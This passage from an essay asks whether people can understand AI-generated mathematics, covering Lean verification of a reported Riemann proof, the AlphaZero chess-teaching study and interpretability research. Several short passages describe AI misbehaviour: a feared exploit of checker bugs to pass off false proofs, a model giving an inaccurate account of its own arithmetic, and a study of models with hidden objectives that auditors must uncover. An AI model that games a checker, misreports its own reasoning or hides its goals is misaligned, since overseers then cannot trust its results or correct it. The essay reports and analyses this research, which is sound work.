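Hanson answered the problem of excessive length by arguing that groups of people have no fixed limit on the complexity they can handle, even if individuals do. Around a hundred mathematicians took several decades and tens of thousands of pages to produce the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Dividing a 100,000-page proof among 100 readers would cut the reading time from 27 years to 100 days. But each reader would understand only 1 per cent of the proof, and if the main idea lay in how the parts fitted together, they might all miss it.

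A better method is to shorten the explanation. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, which gives the average spacing of prime numbers, in 1896. In 1980 Donald Newman found a much simpler argument, and Don Zagier later presented a complete version in four pages. That simplification took most of a century, and how long humans take to understand an AI's discovery may depend on how much faster its explanation can be simplified.

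### Checking without understanding

People can use a result before they understand it if they can check it some other way. Checking a result is often far easier than finding it. To factor 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, you have to rule out 22 of them before you reach 83, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The logic problem 3-SAT shows how large the difference between finding an answer and checking one can become. It asks for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. With 100 choices, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, but checking a proposed answer against 400 conditions means looking up at most 1,200 alternatives. Computer scientists had long conjectured that the time needed to find an answer must grow exponentially with the number of choices, a conjecture called the Exponential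 Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, so finding an answer is not as hard as they had supposed. Whether finding an answer can always be nearly as easy as checking one, known as the P versus NP question, is still open.

Mathematical proofs can have the same advantage. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof without any insight into it. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read it.

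A human proof appeared within hours of Alpöge's. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent 12 years on the 940-page draft, written without AI. His teacher, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad, had studied it for months, and they had planned to spend another year refining it and showing it to experts before publishing. Its correctness was still undecided when it came out. The AI proof was far longer, but experts needed about a day to certify it because it was in Lean.

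They also had to be sure that the computer had checked the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests: the formal statement must express the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Computers can do most of this work, but only people can decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it beforehand.

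The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean and its rivals, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had never seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

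This is a strong answer to the fear that people will have to take a superintelligence's mathematics on trust, but it is much less useful outside mathematics. If a superintelligence proposed a new tax system, no short formal statement would capture everything people wanted from it. They could try it in one city, but the worst effects might take ten years to appear. People can therefore delegate most safely where they can specify a good result exactly, which is rarely possible in politics.

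### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People can check a machine's answer without learning the method that produced it. Testing whether they can also learn a superhuman method requires a machine that is clearly better than people and a way to measure what people learn from it. Chess provides both. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

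AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that positions where the concept matters score highly along it. They looked for directions that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse lines it had considered.

The researchers then removed most of the candidate concepts. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether that version chose the stronger one's moves in new positions. To check that a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's play.

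The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first, though by different amounts. They could not simply have remembered the answers, because the final positions were new.

The evidence is limited because there were only four players. If the lessons had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that solved the puzzles without the lessons, so practice could have raised the scores. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so they may have discarded those that people would find hardest.

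Even so, this is the most direct evidence against the goldfish analogy. The grandmasters seem to have learned something about chess from a program far stronger than they are, which no goldfish has done from a grandmaster. They learned from examples, without a verbal explanation, much as apprentices learn a craft. But they picked up only a few of AlphaZero's ideas and did not become as strong as it is.

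### How far people have digested the AI proofs

The mathematical results of 2026 test human understanding on a larger scale, and people have absorbed some of them quickly. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding much of it, although researchers can now use AI to simplify proofs too.

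On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts also worked through this proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, who had helped to develop some of the techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." The readers were therefore unusually well prepared, and although they had not seen the connections themselves, they could follow them once the AI had made them.

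The proof of the full hypothesis has been much harder to absorb. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero only on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. *Quanta* reported on the day of the announcement that Alpöge had withheld the written version because Claude's attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

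Even Alpöge, who worked most closely with Claude, did not fully follow it. In his announcement, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had guided Claude through repeated attempts, and his expertise mattered a great deal, but he said the AI left him behind near the end.

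Other people have nevertheless worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and reduces it to three steps:

1. Certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout some very long ranges of numbers, each running from a number Y to Y^1.5 (from 10,000 to a million, for example). There are such ranges however far out you look.
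2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums past that limit, so there are no zeros there.
3. The function is symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which relies on chains of constructions called theta lifts. A chain has about √x links, where x is the number at which the sum is evaluated, so it has about a thousand links when x is a million. The atlas connects each component to the Lean code, but its makers had individually examined only some of the terms in the first step.

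People can know the plan of a proof without knowing why it works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the proof appeared, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By 30 November no person had read all of the code. Interest is intense, though, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

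Two weeks is too short to judge whether the proof will stay obscure. Alpöge expects it to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and has said he bets most of it is unnecessary. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the history of the prime number theorem suggests that the proof could be simplified, though perhaps not immediately.

The ideas in the proof may already be familiar to people. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it contains basically "all number theory produced in the last 50 years", which suggests known material used on an unusually large scale. Zador argues in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to need no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deeper search of possible chess moves. But Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, and the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas in this proof". If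 Zador is right, the proof is closer to Sullivan's larger computer than to Vinge's goldfish bowl.

Some philosophers think a proof that nobody understands does not count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The theorem is still certain under their definition, because the Lean check establishes that it is true. But they are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

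### Reading the machine itself

If an AI cannot explain its methods, researchers may be able to discover them by studying its internal workings, a field called interpretability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

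People can easily understand the method the model actually used, although nobody taught the model this method and the model did not report it. This fits Vinge's later picture, in which the part of a mind that talks may know little about the part that does the work. People therefore cannot rely on a machine's own explanation of how it thinks.

The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it missed much of what the model was doing. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human effort to analyse. If an hour's work covered ten words, a 60,000-page proof with 400 words on each page would take 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 working years. Researchers would need AI to do most of the reading, and they would then have to check that AI's account.

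Interpretability has also helped people identify goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that people can sometimes discover a goal that a model does not reveal, but the teams were looking for a goal that other people had planted. A goal that arose by itself, in a machine clever enough to anticipate the search, would be much harder to find.

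### Testing for a closed mind

The evidence so far supports a practical kind of incomprehensibility, in which AI can produce correct arguments faster than people can absorb them. The backlog could keep growing even if people could understand every argument in it. Suppose machines produce 100 important proofs a year and mathematicians can digest 20. After five years, 400 would be waiting. People might soon use most of mathematics without understanding it, even though no one had met an idea too deep for humans.

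There is no good evidence yet for the stronger kind of incomprehensibility, in which no human could understand an idea no matter how much time they had. AlphaZero's concepts and the quasi-Riemann proof count somewhat against it, but neither came from a mind that was superhuman in every field. A true superintelligence might use kinds of concepts that nobody has encountered.

According to Sullivan's corollary, people might never notice such a limit in themselves. Researchers could still look for signs of one by extending the chess experiment. They would take an idea that an AI uses reliably and confirm that a much weaker AI can learn it from examples. They would then have the best available AI teachers give many able people years of lessons, and test those people on new problems. If the weak AI always learned the idea and no person ever did, McGinn's cognitive closure would become the most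 likely explanation. If people learned it slowly, the obstacle would be time.

Practical limits on human understanding are easier to measure than limits in principle. For each major AI proof, mathematicians could record how long it takes until someone who did not work on it can explain the argument at a blackboard and use it to prove something else. Altman's proposed limit on how far AI outstrips human understanding would need a measure like this. If the delay stayed at a few weeks while the proofs got harder, that would suggest AI was getting better at explaining proofs as fast as it was getting better at finding them. If the delay grew from weeks to decades, Vinge's "qualitatively less understandable" would be a fair description of the world, even if Deutsch was right that nothing is permanently beyond our understanding.
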